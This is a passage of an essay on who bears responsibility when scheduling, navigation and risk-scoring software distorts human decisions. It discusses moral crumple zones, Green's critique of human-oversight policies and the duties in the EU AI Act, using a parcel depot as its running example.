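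At the next stage, many professionals use the same tool, such as planning software for every depot in a group. The analyst can't meet all the managers, some of whom the firm hasn't hired yet, and so relies on pilot groups or invented typical users. The managers also disagree about how to model their work, and no compromise will suit them all. The analyst can therefore foresee the needs of an average depot but not every local difference. Each manager knows their own depot, though perhaps less well after years of ethical deskilling, but can only use the settings the analyst provided. If fairness at a rural depot depends on who gets home before dark, and the analyst has never heard of the problem, the manager will have no setting for it.

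Giving managers more control would help, though Bellenguez and colleagues point out that it also has a drawback. Nobody can guarantee at the design stage how managers will use that control. For example, an analyst might add a fatigue indicator to the screen, and a manager might ignore it in favour of something else.

The last stage is a tool for the public, such as a navigation app. The analyst can learn from data on a huge number of journeys, but has no single client to question about what the tool is for. Users have no professional training or code of ethics to draw on, and may not think their choices affect anyone else. One driver who takes a short cut down a quiet street does almost no harm, but when thousands get the same suggestion, residents get a traffic jam and the town may have to pay for roadworks. Bellenguez and colleagues call this a stacking effect, and observe that no individual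 could have measured it until the apps had been in use for years.

The first developers of navigation apps had a good excuse for not foreseeing that the apps would send traffic through residential streets. Newspapers were reporting the problem by 2017, so anyone who has designed such an app since then could have foreseen it.

Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that everyone involved shares the responsibility, and that society as a whole has to set the limits. This explains why the question is difficult but does less to answer it, because the newest driver can't complain to society as a whole. Their teaching exercise shows how hard it would be to agree on those limits. At a summer school in Aussois, France, in 2023, participants discussed how to design a more ethical navigation tool. They considered keeping routes away from schools, nudging people to share cars and even limiting travel altogether.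 They prioritised different values, which could have led to different technical choices.

### The person who makes the final choice

One position is that the user is responsible because the user decides. The manager knows the driver, sees the plan and can refuse it. Users can also have more power than the people above them realise. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that if caseworkers at an employment service may do as they like with an algorithm's recommendations, the officials who chose the algorithm have no control over the results. Even when caseworkers may change only a small share of the recommendations, officials who ignore those changes can choose the wrong algorithm. Such power normally brings responsibility. Holding users responsible also has a practical benefit, because a manager who expects to answer for the plan has more reason to ring the driver.

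A person can be allowed to refuse a tool's recommendation without being in control of the decision. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment apparently gave risk more weight without realising it, and it seems harsh to blame people for an influence they couldn't detect. The rules around the software also matter. Yasseri and colleagues imagine two organisations that use the same AI system to divide up work. In one, a manager decides whether to adopt its recommendations. In the other, the recommendations are default assignments and staff have to justify any override, which makes refusing much harder.

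Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technical system and the people who built and chose it.

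*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites Elish's work and describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system matched him to a suspect. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said on television that "what failed was a horrible investigation" and that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, because they chose to use a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the large American city with the highest share of Black residents.

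The officers weren't blameless, though. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, and a detective who knew the 96% figure and still relied on the match alone made a serious mistake. The idea of a crumple zone fits best when the operator lacked the time, information or authority to act differently, and it stops being useful if it excuses everyone who works with a machine.

### Designers and employers

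A second position holds designers responsible for the foreseeable effects of their tools on people's judgement. The analyst chooses the formula and the display before any manager sees a plan, and those choices affect every depot that uses the software. A designer doesn't need to foresee harm to this particular driver, only that somebody is likely to lose out on whatever the screen omits. Designers also have less excuse for ignorance since Chang and colleagues published their experiments in 2024, which gave good reason to expect that managers will favour distance if the screen shows it as a number and describes the sharing of heavy work in words.

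Designers can reply that the size of the effect depends on the setting. The same risk tool clearly changed judges' decisions in Utah but made almost no overall difference in Dane County. The client may also have insisted on the display. A designer who tries to correct managers' judgement also has to decide how much weight fairness deserves, and it is odd to leave that decision to a software company.

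This reply limits what designers owe, but they still owe quite a lot. The analyst doesn't have to decide how much fairness is worth to tell the firm what the formula omits, test the screen on managers before selling it, or give managers a way to record why they rejected a plan. An analyst who does none of this can't fairly say that everything depended on the user.

A third position puts the responsibility on the organisation that sets the targets and workloads. At the depot, the firm bought the software and decides how many plans the manager must approve, what earns a bonus and who has to explain an override. The evidence on incentives and time supports this position well. Pay strongly affected people's choices in the water-plant experiment. At the software company that doubled its output, management set the target and the number of reviewers didn't keep pace, so it would be unfair to blame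 individual reviewers for the changes that no person read.

Blaming "the firm" may mean that nobody in particular has to do anything. A firm also can't easily judge software if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The firm's best defence is that a decent employer may be unable to fix the problem alone if a depot that allows its drivers some slack loses contracts to one that doesn't. But this is also an argument for rules that bind every employer.

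### Choices between public values

The fourth position is that democratic bodies should make the choices between public values, such as how much liberty to give up to reduce crime, or whose children should start school at 7:15. Voters can remove a council that chooses badly, but not a software company's analyst. Bellenguez and colleagues write that analysts are neither trained nor mandated to deal with political issues. When people expect a technical solution to settle a political controversy, they hide both the controversy and the responsibility of whoever should have decided it. The analysts then share responsibility for the political results, even though nobody gave them a mandate.

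This argument also limits caseworkers' discretion, since an override may work against a public decision. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that caseworkers in different districts can each decide sensibly and still miss the overall goal if they don't coordinate.

As a remedy, officials could choose an algorithm on the assumption that caseworkers will use their freedom in the least helpful way. Let A be an algorithm, π a way that caseworkers might respond to it, and F(π) the result by the officials' own standards. The officials then choose the A that gives the highest value of

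min F(π), taken over every response π that A leaves open.

Suppose one algorithm scores 10 if caseworkers follow it and 2 if they resist it, while another scores 8 and 6. The rule selects the second because its worst score is higher. The rule protects the officials' goals, but it counts every departure from them as a loss, even when the caseworker knew something important that the officials had missed.

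A vote doesn't guarantee that anybody noticed the missing goal, either. Boston's School Committee approved the new start times the evening before families learned how much their mornings would change. A public body can't set the weights in every piece of software, and a majority may care very little about a small group such as drivers. The position is most convincing for tools that governments use and for minimum standards that apply to everyone, such as rest breaks, but it gives a private depot no guidance on how to divide the heavy stops.

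### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments have mostly responded to these problems by requiring a person to oversee the tool. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

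Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People also tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. The underlying difficulty is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

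The second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, even though it had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may never do so.

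Officials can also promote a tool while playing down its role in decisions. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by saying it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. This lets the agency take credit for good results and blame caseworkers for bad ones. Green thinks even effective oversight would leave part of this problem, because oversight would make it harder to argue that an agency should never have adopted the tool.

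Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would forbid some uses. Whether other uses are appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
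|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If people will be working with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing the combination with laypeople first and then with practitioners, and monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could reject the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the City Council has discussed it in public and approved it.

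### Objections to the burden of proof

Green assumes that oversight doesn't work until someone proves that it does. The evidence may be too mixed to justify that. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and the university admissions officers barely changed their decisions when a score moved. But the proposal still makes sense if oversight works in some settings. It requires the agency to find out what happens with its own staff and tool, and variation between settings is a good reason to do that.

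Deciding what counts as passing is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, and that tests for this will be complex. Green lets the meaning of "improves" depend on the context, and gives accuracy and fairness as common standards. An agency could pass on accuracy by showing that judges predict rearrest better with a score, even if those judges gave liberty less weight than before. The test would also have to check whether the judges stand by their decisions on reflection.

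Green's advice on missing criteria is also very strict. If an algorithm ignores something essential to the decision, the agency should add it or, if that isn't possible, stop using the algorithm. Agencies that took this literally would have to give up almost every tool whose users also care about goals that are hard to measure. Those that added a rough measure instead would expose the goal to Goodhart's law. Green does offer an alternative by recommending research on tools that support a decision without recommending an answer. A tool that offers a varied list of near-optimal plans could be one.

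The proposal could also keep poor procedures in place, because an agency that has to run two sets of experiments before replacing one may decide not to. Unaided judges don't have to prove that they decide well, and the New York bail research suggests that many of them decide poorly. Green answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms. That is true, but those reforms wouldn't have to pass the same test.

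Public approval, like human oversight, can legitimise a flawed tool. A council may approve a formula it doesn't understand, and the agency can then cite the vote to defend it. Green calls public participation in such decisions an open challenge. Even so, a written report gives critics something more specific to challenge than an assurance that staff have the final say.

### What European law requires

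The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to make human oversight a legal duty. It divides that duty between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement.

The official text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers have to be able to:

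- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- stay aware of the tendency to rely, or over-rely, on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, which includes some facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule might have prevented the arrest in Detroit. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from the rule if they consider it disproportionate.

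The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

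These duties partly match the third position, since they make the employer choose and equip the overseer. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It also requires employers to inform workers, but not to let them influence the formula.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the dates.

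| Type of system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

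According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready. The amendment also weakened a duty that covers more than high-risk systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Most of this may not apply to the depot. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the high-risk uses, but Annex III covers task allocation only when it is based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. Software that assigns stops according to each driver's past speed would probably qualify, while software that only groups addresses into rounds and leaves the manager to assign the drivers probably wouldn't. The product rules are unlikely to cover what Annex III leaves out, because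 under the amending regulation a system intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation has no safety function. If a private firm installs high-risk software before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties won't apply to it.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that people who use a navigation app on a private trip have no duties as deployers. That is sensible, since nobody could train every motorist to oversee an app, but it leaves responsibility for the stacking effect with the companies that make the apps and the authorities that run the roads. The Act also lets member states protect workers more strongly than it does.

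### Accurate tools that shift priorities

Suppose the depot's software does count as high-risk. The manager understands how it works, knows that people can rely on software too much, reads the figures of 430 and 440 kilometres correctly, and is free to choose plan D or switch the system off. The manager still chooses plan B, because a ten-kilometre difference is easier to see than a difference in fairness. The manager's judgement is therefore distorted even though everything on Article 14's list is in place.

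Article 14 names only one effect on judgement, automation bias. But a person can give a number too much weight without trusting software too much, as in the hotel experiment, where there was no software to trust. No duty in Articles 14 or 26 mentions giving a number too much weight.

Some of the wording could be stretched to cover it. A system's "limitations" might include the goals that its formula omits, and the provider would then have to make sure that overseers understood them. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and could adopt this reading there. That would be a real improvement, but the depot manager already knows that the software leaves out fairness, and knowing about an omission doesn't necessarily stop it from affecting a choice.

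Article 14 also aims only to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those risks could include driver exhaustion or discrimination against one group of drivers, but usually not an ugly building or a weakened political purpose, however much the tool had contributed to it.

The closest match may be Article 5, which has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. It covers techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have. This seems very close to the opening section's definition of distortion, but the ban applies only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A vendor that shows a manager accurate distances isn't using such a technique, but one that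 deliberately hides fair plans to make its savings look better might be.

So there is a gap in the law, but it isn't clear that legislators should close it with a new duty. Every display gives some facts more prominence than others, and a ban on shifting people's priorities would cover every dashboard in Europe. A narrower rule might work better. It could require providers to state which important goals the tool doesn't measure, and to test whether users choose differently when the format of the information changes. Chang and colleagues' method would make that test fairly cheap.

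### The newest driver's complaint

Each of the four positions identifies something real at the depot, because each party controlled a different part of what happened to the driver.

| | What they controlled | What they could have known | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | Whether to accept plan B | Who had the tower blocks last week | Ignoring it, if there was time to act |
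| The analyst | The formula, the display and the ways to reject a plan | That the formula ignores how drivers share the work | Hiding the omission, or giving managers no way to correct for it |
| The firm | The workload, the bonus, the rule on overrides and the choice of software | Complaints from drivers at all its depots | Making the fair choice slow or costly |
| Lawmakers | Minimum rest and rules on equal treatment | Patterns across the whole industry | Leaving decent firms to compete with harsh ones |

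How much responsibility each bears depends on the facts. Suppose the manager had an hour to approve four plans, had no bonus at stake and had heard the driver's complaint the week before. The manager is then mainly responsible, and the software's ranking of B first would be a poor excuse. Now suppose that 60 plans arrived that morning, the manager's bonus depended on cost per parcel and any override needed a written reason. The firm is then mainly responsible, because it arranged the work so that almost any manager would have approved B.

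One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The firm's bonus doesn't excuse a manager who knew about the driver and had time to help, and the manager's approval doesn't excuse an analyst who assured the firm that the software planned rounds fairly. Lawmakers have the weakest link to this complaint because they don't decide who climbs the stairs on a given day, though they could require rest breaks or give workers a say in how software divides their work.

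The driver should still take the complaint to the firm first. Only the firm can give the manager more time, change the bonus and demand a different screen from the vendor. It can also ask drivers at every depot whether the same thing is happening to them. It may also hold the best evidence, because the software's log for the whole morning would show 60 approvals in an hour, whereas a single entry would show only that the manager approved plan B.
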